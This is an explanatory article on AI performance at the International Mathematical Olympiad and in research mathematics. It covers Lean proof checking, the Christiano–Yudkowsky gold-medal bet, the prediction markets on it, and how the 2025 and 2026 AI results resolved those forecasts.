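# Mathematical Olympiad and Research Mathematics Results as Tests of AI Timeline Forecasts

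## The olympiad, the forecasters and their dispute over AGI dates

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, meaning AI that can do most non-physical human work at least as well as people. Some forecasters give a single date and others give probabilities by date, and they disagree by decades. These forecasts are hard to judge, partly because AGI does not exist yet and partly because people define it differently. But forecasters have also put probabilities on narrower events in mathematics, and some of those events have happened, so those forecasts can be checked. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, in July 2025, and full marks in July 2026. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.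 It is less clear how much the accuracy of someone's mathematics forecasts should affect confidence in their AGI date.

### How the olympiad works

More than 110 countries send teams to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each with up to six students who are under 20 and not yet at university. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the students work alone on two consecutive days, with four and a half hours each day to solve three problems using only writing and drawing instruments. The problems require only school-level knowledge of algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks a competent mathematics undergraduate might find the first problem of each day routine, while the last can be very hard even for a professional.

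Every answer has to be a complete written proof. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42, and a contestant who finds the right number but doesn't prove it gets at most one point. According to the IMO, only a few of the 600 or more contestants score 42 in a typical year, and in some years nobody does.

The leader and deputy leader of the student's own team mark each script, and coordinators from the host country mark it independently. Both groups use a marking scheme that the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, approved before the contest. They then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a more senior coordinator, then to one above them, and finally to the Jury.

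The Jury chooses the score needed for gold after the contest. Medals should go to at most half the contestants (unless two thirds of the Jury vote otherwise), and golds, silvers and bronzes should stand in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to roughly one sixth of that half, or one contestant in twelve. The share varies because many students tie on the same total and the Jury can only draw the line between totals. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) lists 72 golds in 2025 and 55 in 2026, or about 11% and 8% of contestants. Since 2015 the Jury has voted on these boundaries from charts of medal numbers, without seeing which scores they correspond to, so that team leaders are less tempted to favour their own students.

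The score needed for gold changes from year to year, which makes an AI gold harder to forecast. In three of the ten contests before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. In 2025 the mark was 35, exactly five complete solutions. Shortly before that contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because people and AI systems find different problems hard, but only the human scores determine the gold mark. Forecasts of an AI gold medal therefore depended partly on problems that the Jury hadn't chosen yet.

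### Contest problems and research problems

A country that proposes an olympiad problem must also submit a solution, so contestants know that a proof exists and that school-level methods are enough to find it. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, thinks the common comparison of mathematics with chess suits contests reasonably well because of this guarantee, the fixed syllabus and the large archive of past problems to train on. Research offers none of these. A conjecture may be false, or true but beyond the reach of every method in the literature. It may also be impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of mathematics, like the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

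Research problems take hundreds of times longer than olympiad problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who last took part in a contest in 1988, warns students in *On requests for career advice* not to expect the "cut-and-dried, neat flavour" of olympiad problems in graduate study. Tao says a research problem generally takes months, though a few take only weeks, and that sometimes the best strategy is to put the problem away and come back in a couple of years.

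Research proofs can also be harder to mark than olympiad answers. Olympiad markers have a marking scheme and several known solutions. A research proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one false lemma invalidates any part of the argument that relies on it, so checking the proof may take serious work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) met this problem at small scale when eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten questions from their own unpublished research. All ten had known proofs of about five pages or less, but human experts still had to grade the answers because one question can have several correct proofs.

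Abouzaid and colleagues regard contest questions as "an artificial domain", but they are nearly as cautious about their own test. They describe proving a well-formed statement as the final and best-specified stage of research, after choosing the question and building the theory needed to answer it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. The proof depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new account of how such objects change. Forecasts about AI and famous open problems also mostly concern the final stage. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be proving a statement that Bernhard Riemann had already formulated.

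### What a Lean proof is

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas. They leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and a proof is accepted if expert readers find no mistake. This works well, but only if someone competent has time to read the proof.

Lean is a programming language that can check proofs mechanically. As Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, the user states a theorem in a precise formal language and writes a proof, and Lean tests every step against a small set of logical rules. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. Aryal's example is the claim that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c* + 1. Even this simple claim takes two steps in Lean. The user first derives *a* ≤ *c* from the two given facts, then applies a library result that anything at most *c* is also at most *c* + 1. Lean translates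 the proof into a single object called the proof term, which a small trusted part of the program, the kernel, then checks, so nobody has to trust the human or machine that wrote the proof.

Writing mathematics out at this level of detail is slow for people. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalize the prime number theorem, first proved in 1896, in Lean. Volunteers worked through a list of intermediate goals at weekends, and a workshop then finished the rest in five eight-hour days. AI systems can produce much longer formal proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Liu, and no referee will read them all.

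The kernel checks proofs but not statements, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, points out how easy it is to write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, when the formula means something else. A user can also add a false axiom or skip a step with a placeholder. Lean has a command that exposes both tricks by listing everything a proof assumes. No command detects a mistranslated statement, so a person who knows the mathematics still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the whole proof. Lean's main library, mathlib, has versions of some famous statements, including the Riemann hypothesis, that its maintainers have already checked.

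### Superforecasters, domain experts and lab insiders

Three kinds of people supply most of the forecasts at issue. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. Domain experts are people chosen for a survey or tournament because they know the subject. Lab insiders work at or lead the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The general public also makes forecasts, through prediction markets and open platforms such as Metaculus. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that a Metaculus question about the date of AGI had drawn nearly 2,000 responses by February 2026.

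The "AI experts" in forecasting surveys are usually not staff at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The largest recent panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy, 68 were economists, 76 were computer scientists and 76 came from the AI industry. Only 20 of the industry group worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the accuracy of the panel's median is not a measure of how well the people building the models forecast.

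Experts on the panel disagreed widely, but their professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared professional groups across many questions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above what chance alone would produce. However, the sample included too few employees of the leading labs to show much about lab insiders. Insiders are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but their companies raise money on the promise of those systems, which is a reason to discount what they say. Either that access or that financial interest could lead them to forecast early dates, and the dates alone don't show which did.

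### The gap in 2025

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a later estimate that August, when he thought something one could reasonably call AGI was maybe five to ten years away, possibly closer to five.

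LEAP's first surveys, from the second half of the same year, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to eventually pick that scenario as the best match for reality, and 28% to pick a "slow" scenario in which AI is little more than a useful assistant. The panel therefore expected that, even three years after the later of Amodei's two dates, only a minority would say something like his world had arrived. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Press coverage drew the same contrast, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

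The panel does disagree with the leaders, but more with some than with others. Hassabis's range starts in 2030 and is hard to call inconsistent with the panel's answers. The two sides also answered different questions, since the leaders talked about capabilities in interviews and essays while the panel guessed how a future vote would go. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI dates in a later wave, which its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers.

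### Why mathematics, and what counts as a checkable forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute wants LEAP's forecasts to be detailed and verifiable, so that it can track which forecasters are most accurate. Mathematics suits such forecasts. The olympiad takes place every July on dates known months ahead, and its problems become public straight afterwards. The correctness of research results is also objective in principle, and Liu adds that mathematics is free of the noise of the physical world. By contrast, a claim that AI has sped up drug discovery might take a decade of trials to settle. Forecasts about the olympiad were also made in advance. As early as 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and domain experts when an AI would win olympiad gold.

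A checkable forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is the written rule for deciding whether the event happened. Amodei's prediction has a deadline and a loosely defined event, but no probability and no rule for deciding when AI has become better than almost everyone at almost everything. LEAP's scenario question has a deadline and a rule (the panel votes), but forecasters answer with the share of the panel they expect to choose each scenario, not with a probability. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone 99% sure of it would both write down 30%. The institute at first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

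The probability matters because a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance is not refuted when it happens, but does lose credibility relative to one who gave it 60%.

Resolution criteria cause the most trouble in practice, even in mathematics. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six olympiad problems, enough for a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and had several days to work, while the students had four and a half hours per paper. An AI earned silver that year under a rule that considers only the score, but not under one that also applies the contest's time limit. A forecaster who had put 90% on the event would look excellent or terrible depending on which rule the question specified.

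## Bets and market prices on an olympiad gold medal before July 2025

### The IMO Grand Challenge

Most early forecasts of an AI gold medal refer to the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal from a group of researchers, several of them Lean developers, to build an AI that could win one. The rules require the AI to take each problem as a formal statement in Lean and answer with a Lean proof that the kernel can check within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a solution. The AI would have the same four and a half hours per paper as the students, with unlimited computing power but no internet access, and it couldn't earn partial credit. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest, so that anyone could confirm it hadn't seen the problems in advance.

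People close to the project did not expect a gold medal soon. In September 2020 Quanta Magazine called the challenge a moonshot, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected that a Lean entry in that year's contest would "probably get a zero". In 2021 a maintainer of mathlib wrote on the Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, that even one point out of 42 would be extremely impressive.

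The rules also left a gap for the many olympiad problems that ask contestants to find an answer and then prove it correct, because a formal statement of the theorem would normally contain the answer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complained on the Lean Zulip (2023) that two of the three problems on the first day of that year's olympiad were of this kind, and that he had never worked out how to formalise them. The organisers had published their rules only as a preliminary proposal and, according to one user of the Lean Zulip (2025), never made them official. Forecasters who used the challenge as a resolution criterion had to decide some of the rules themselves.

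### The exchange of November 2021

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, were arguing online about how predictable AI progress is. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had competed in the 2008 olympiad, expected trends mostly to continue, with few shocks. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a trend might continue or break, and that people tend to identify the right trend to extrapolate only in hindsight. Christiano was frustrated that each of them could read the same events as support for his own view, and wanted numerical predictions in advance. Theorem proving was one of the few subjects where their predictions differed and could be checked soon.

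Christiano first put the Grand Challenge significantly more than five years away. When Yudkowsky said that a win in 2024 would be no surprise at all, Christiano put the chance of one at about 1%. Another participant noted that Metaculus forecasters put the chance by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He had doubled the Metaculus figure because it looked too low, and said he would have to look into it before going higher. He also dismissed the open-source rule as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and limited his forecast to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, wording that later caused trouble.

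Christiano next put the probability of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. He then considered how a very impressive automated theorem prover would have done at each of the ten olympiads from 2011 to 2020. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and quite possible in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He doubled his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder task of solving the most difficult problem on the paper.

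### The terms of February 2022

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two olympiad problems and many easier contest problems. This prompted Christiano to formally record his disagreement with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put his own probability at under 8%, and Yudkowsky's at over 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold at an olympiad from 2022 to 2025 under the Grand Challenge's time limits. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) described the bet as reflecting their different views on how continuous and predictable AI progress is.

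Both men therefore thought gold by 2025 was unlikely. They bet "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits, rather than money. Yudkowsky's forecast of "over 16%" could have meant any probability up to 100%, so Christiano invited him to publish a higher figure if he had one. After an email to Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

Christiano also gave under 4% to an AI solving the "hardest problem" at any of the same four contests. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The hardest problem would normally be number 6, the last one on the second day. Number 3 would replace it if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In 2024, number 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved number 6 but not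 number 3.

Other people's reactions suggest that neither man's number was extreme. One commenter gave 30%, on the intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that academics in AI would mostly side with him, but he was uneasy about the bet. He would have preferred to be nearer 50% himself, with Yudkowsky holding the more unusual position.

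### Easy years and easy problems

Christiano's 8% mostly reflected the chance of a year with enough machine-friendly problems and a low gold cutoff. He thought computers could already handle much of olympiad geometry, along with inequalities in three variables and many equations where the unknown is a function or a whole number. Problems 1 and 4, the easiest on each day, also looked within reach. He thought problems that require inventing an approach from scratch, usually in combinatorics, were very hard for machines, but in a favorable year an AI could skip those and still get gold.

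It would also have four attempts, from 2022 to 2025. If those olympiads were random draws from the same mix as the ten he reviewed, there was about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one would be as favourable as 2011 or 2015. His estimate was much lower than 59% because somebody would still have had to build the very impressive prover.

Daniel Paleka, who won a silver medal in 2016 and had served on the jury of another olympiad, thought Christiano had forgotten how many points a machine could earn. A program that turns geometry into systems of polynomial equations could earn 14 points in a year with two geometry problems. If it also solved the easiest combinatorics problem and one in algebra or number theory, it would reach 28, enough for gold in a lenient year. Paleka thought an AI could have scored 35 in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. The people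 who choose the problems don't mind if one can be solved by calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours. Paleka therefore thought an AI was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, and that Christiano's probabilities for the two were too close together.

Another commenter thought the ratio should move the other way, because the "hardest" problem might be trivial for a computer in some years. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality with a one-line proof for a suitable program. Christiano largely agreed. He estimated perhaps a 10% chance of a three-variable inequality in the hardest slot over the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had given the whole event. He kept the 4% and said it would be fair to mark him down if an AI won that way.

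In 2025, Christiano wrote a long comment on the Manifold market that tracked the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said his main worry in 2022 had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points were enough, and that he had thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to do hard combinatorics. He explained that his lowest early numbers were too low because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Christiano then wanted to stay consistent with those numbers, which made his 8% forecast lower than it would otherwise have been. But he didn't think this was the main reason he was doing badly, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

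### What gold was supposed to show

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to vastly superhuman AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take the medal as a sign that his error bars were too narrow in general.

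That is a large reaction to a school contest, but he gave reasons for not reacting more strongly. He had never worked on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there would be little evidence about progress in crowded fields. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods. A silver or bronze medal wouldn't change his view at all, because he had put the probability of one of those at about 20%.

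Yudkowsky was less specific. In the 2021 exchange he had named fast progress on olympiad proofs as evidence for his view of the future, and huge economic growth before superhuman AI as evidence for Christiano's. In the comments on the 2022 post he stressed that he had first offered several predictions that would favor Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Most of these could not resolve for decades.

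By 2023 Christiano seemed to think an early gold would mean more. Commenting on another olympiad bet, he wrote that if an AI won gold that year, he would expect transformative AI well before 2030. He thought olympiad problems were easier than the work of human scientists, but not by a lot. He expected that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, with suitable training data, would probably close the gap.

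### The Manifold market

Manifold is a prediction site where people trade in a play currency called mana. Austin Chen, a co-founder, opened a market on the bet soon after Christiano's post, and its price became the usual way to judge who was winning. For instance, when Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal score, a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* used the market price to work out how much credit Yudkowsky could expect.

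| Date | Price of "yes" | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | A reader of Christiano's post bets against gold |
| July 2024 | 69% | Google DeepMind's silver-medal score |
| Autumn 2024 | 70–72% | After OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | After o3, its successor |
| February 2025 | 91% | DeepMind's paper on AlphaGeometry 2 |
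| 12 July 2025 | 45% | Three days before the contest |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announces a gold-medal score |

The price rose about 30 points when DeepMind made its announcement in July 2024. It had already risen about 20 points when a news site published the story and then retracted it. The effect of o3 on the price was harder to justify. In January 2025, one sceptic on Manifold pointed out that AlphaProof had caused the original jump and that DeepMind had been quiet about it since. Another trader noted that o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs. The optimists answered that there were now two independent routes to gold.

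The price also depended on the wording. Chen had promised to resolve the market "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success, but the two had described different events. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's required only that the capability exist by the end of 2025. One of them might therefore have accepted a gold from a model trained in autumn 2025 on data that included the July problems. Chen confirmed on Manifold in autumn 2024 that the end-of-year deadline still stood. Around the same time, Manifold closed a version of the market that offered cash prizes because the criteria weren't good enough. In spring 2025, a Manifold trader complained that nobody could be more than 80% confident about what "two random people" would consider fair. When asked on the site how likely he was to rule on the question, Yudkowsky said he expected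 that he and Christiano would work it out and hopefully write it up.

Christiano ruled in January 2025 that only the 2025 contest could still count. He then posted much more detailed terms, which the *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported that June. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in any formal system, but only complete solutions would count towards the gold mark. It had to finish each day's paper in four and a half hours. Its makers had to fix the software, the settings and the computers before the contest, and couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. They could mark their own answers if the result looked defensible. Christiano gave the AI an 8% chance under these terms, and would have given it 10% if attempts at the 2025 problems had been allowed until the end of the year.

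These terms may have contributed to the fall from 91% to 45%, but they can't fully explain it. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a separate market with its own fixed rules, also fell, from 77% in January to 52% shortly before it resolved. It required a result on the 2025 problems, under the students' time limits, reported within a month. Traders in both markets had seen leading language models score under 5% on the proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad that spring, although a newer Google model soon scored about 25%. They also worried that the organisers might choose problems that were hard for AI, or that the labs might not enter or might exceed the time limit to get a better score.

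A small change in the question made a much bigger difference than any of this. In early July 2025, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%. The only important added condition was that the developer had to have released the model, or described it in detail in a public paper, before the contest. However, only nine people had traded in this market.

### Metaculus and the real-money contract

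Metaculus opened its main question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), on 8 March 2021. Each forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines these. The combined median moved from 2039 in November 2021 to 2026 in March 2025, when half of the probability lay between 2025 and 2028.

The question required an open-source AI, so it remained unresolved after AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Its median was 21 June 2026 just before the contest, and Metaculus showed an estimate of 15 August 2026 afterward. Someone who missed the open-source condition might think these forecasters were slow to notice the news. A smaller Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, did not require open source but still required a language model that the public could use. Its median was November 2025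 in December 2024, with 15 forecasters, and had slipped to 10 January 2026 by early July 2025.

People could also bet real money on the exchange Polymarket. According to Struct's page tracking the contract, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders produced about $1 million of volume. A commenter on the stricter Manifold market noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Much of that gap probably came from the conditions attached to the Polymarket contract, rather than from people being more careful with dollars than with mana. The contract named two sources for its resolution, the IMO Grand Challenge, which had an open-source rule, and the AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023. The prize offers $5 million for the first gold-level AI whose makers share it publicly and enter it in an approved competition.

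### Two bets for money

In April 2022 some forecasters on LessWrong were warning that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. One milestone was an olympiad gold medal, for which they used Christiano's criteria without the open-source condition. The other six were high scores on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, an enormous training run, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and reliable self-driving by Tesla.

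Two people accepted the bet, one staking $500 against $500 on the 2026 version and the other $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, well before any AI had a gold-medal score, so the other milestones must have decided the bet. It shows that the two expected slow progress in general, but it does not give a separate probability for the olympiad.

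Even the overall probability is easy to misread from the odds. At three to one, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 version and took it because the odds were good. He later said nearly all of the milestones were badly chosen, and cited Paleka's point that Christiano had made olympiad gold sound harder than it was.

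The other bet was about gold alone. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) announced a wager in May 2023 with Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI. The terms followed the Metaculus question without the open-source condition, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. azsantosk thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, no fundamental human advantage would remain. If AI didn't even come close to gold, azsantosk would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that the missing ingredient was better search algorithms, not bigger models. Some readers doubted that winning would show this much. One put the chance of gold at 30–35% for an AI that hadn't trained on earlier contest problems, and added that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities.

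### Which forecasts to keep

The score for each forecaster depends on which of their numbers is used. Christiano moved from "significantly more than five years away" to 8% within days without seeing any new AI results, so his first answers mainly reflect a poor memory of how hard the contest is. The 8% is the fairer figure, and he chose to stand by it. Manifold's last price before the contest was much worse than its price six months earlier. Comparing that last price with two forecasts from 2022 would give the traders three extra years of information. The market's February 2022 price is a better match, although a single trader moved it from 58% to 40%.

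That trader thought 40% was still too high but was reluctant to tie up mana for years. Other people who disagreed with the price had the same reason not to correct it, and Chen considered interest-free loans to fix this. When Manifold brought loans back in 2024, one trader celebrated by offering 10,000 mana on gold at 70%. Play money also lets participants trade with little to lose. One account on the stricter market was a bot that placed ten-mana orders.

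Metaculus forecasts can become outdated. The open-source question had 284 forecasters in March 2025 and 296 after that July's contest, but these totals include people who answered once in 2021 and may never have come back. Metaculus reduces the effect of old forecasts by giving newer ones more weight, but the totals still overstate how many people were paying attention.

Bets are also easier to find when somebody wins them. The post announcing the $500 bet didn't include the odds. azsantosk disclosed them only after DeepMind's silver medal had made winning look very likely. They were even, which implies a probability above 50%. Another LessWrong user said they had backed out of a similar bet, so there was no forecast to score. A reader answering the questions in Barnett and Besiroglu's list said "no" to olympiad gold by 2026 and by 2030, and hardly anyone remembers that prediction.

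## Deciding which olympiad forecasts came true

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in July 2024 came from two specialised systems. AlphaProof started from Lean translations of the problems and solved problems 1, 2 and 6 in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the only geometry problem on the paper, in its own formal language. The four complete solutions earned 28 of 42 points. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by the maker of an AI coding tool.

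In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with a large language model that solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. Both models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English, and both companies reported keeping to the students' time limit of four and a half hours per paper.

OpenAI announced its score first, on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony. It had used an unreleased experimental model without internet access or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof, and OpenAI accepted a score only when all three agreed. The IMO did not mark the proofs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to suggest a Lean version of the contest, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

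Google DeepMind had the IMO's coordinators mark its proofs, and waited until the Monday to announce the result. Its system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before answering. The company had trained it further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, plus some general hints about olympiad questions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). But Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organisers couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

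Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems with Aristotle, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, and posted the proofs online.

The cutoff for gold in 2025 was 35 points, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. Of the 72 students who won gold, 46 were in the same position, with exactly 35. The other 26 scored higher, five of them with full marks.

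Terence Tao responded to the announcements by listing ways a team leader could raise the scores of six students. The leader could give them days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let them work together, hand in only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Google DeepMind had used the first two for its 2024 result. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score if the company hadn't disclosed its method before the contest.

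### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest, held in Shanghai, was harder for the students. The gold mark fell to 29, and only seven of the 666 contestants scored the full 42. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* describes how, within days, two Chinese companies reported full marks for their AI systems: Huawei for Celia, and Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, for dots-note-3.0. RedNote sent its proofs to the IMO's organisers for marking. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit. RedNote said the test prohibited human help.

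RedNote scored 42 points with a branch of its language model and a program built around it that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Van Weelie (2026) pointed out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the version RedNote released in August was not the system that earned this score.

Anthropic ran a simpler test on Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model. It asked for a rigorous proof of each problem, with no tools and no surrounding program, and collected four independent solutions to each. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts checked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave all six full marks. The human marking is better evidence because two of the three models on the panel were Anthropic's own. One solution reached the test's length limit before it was finished, so Anthropic regenerated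 it with less thinking.

Cline tested how cheaply a model could reach a gold-medal score by running eight models on the 2026 problems. Two other models graded the proofs with the authorship hidden, and a third settled disagreements. The scores below combine each model's best result on each problem over several attempts. The prices cover only each model's best run, and the third column excludes partial credit.

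| Model | Points | Points from complete solutions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 35 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 28 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 21 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 21 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 21 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7 | $0.23 |

Cline counts the DeepSeek V4 Flash run as a gold medal for 12 cents. If the scores are right, an official marker would agree, because the olympiad gives partial credit. Christiano's terms for the bet don't count partial credit, so only the first two models would reach 29 points under them. The terms also forbid picking the best of many attempts.

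The scores are uncertain by several points. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four models and reported a score of 42 for each, according to AFP. Cline gave one of the four, Kimi K3, a score of 35. The marking, the number of attempts or the software around the model could explain the difference.

### Gold by the end of 2025

The main question was whether an AI would win gold at an olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had given this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The July 2025 results show that it happened. Google DeepMind's result is the stronger evidence because the IMO marked it, but Christiano's terms also allowed companies to mark their own proofs if the result looked defensible.

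Both systems solved five problems completely, so neither needed partial credit. Each submitted one answer per problem. Deep Think explored many possible solutions but chose among them itself within the time limit, which is different from a company making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. The only evidence that the companies fixed their software, settings and computers before the contest is their own word, so this condition is the hardest to check.

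The disagreement about the deadline did not matter in the end, because a system that took the July exam under contest conditions satisfies both Christiano's wording and Yudkowsky's. The result also made irrelevant an argument from earlier that year, when traders on Manifold disputed whether o3 could settle the bet by reaching gold on the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them.

Before the contest, Christiano allowed proofs in ordinary language. Otherwise, he could have made a technical case for "no", because he had defined his 2022 forecast by reference to the Grand Challenge, which requires Lean proofs, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had written any.

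The same scores meet the gold milestone in Barnett and Besiroglu's list, about two years after the pair conceded their bets. The scores also favour azsantosk in the $500 bet with Michael Vassar, because that bet no longer included the open-source condition.

### Gold in Lean, or with a public model

No system met the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge in 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced no Lean proofs and kept their models closed. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, did write Lean proofs, but it wasn't open source. *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* (2025) mentions releasing the code of Yuclid, Harmonic's geometry program, but Yuclid is only one part of Aristotle.

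Some people wanted to relax the rules after the contest. One user on the Lean community's chat forum suggested that the wider public saw the Lean requirement as a weird restriction. Kevin Buzzard replied that the challenge was "absolutely" intended to require proof assistants and open source.

The IMO 2025 problems also exposed the old gap in the rules for problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published unofficial Lean versions of the problems and noted that all five outside geometry asked for both. Myers also warned that Lean results from several AI systems could not be properly compared if they used different versions of the statements.

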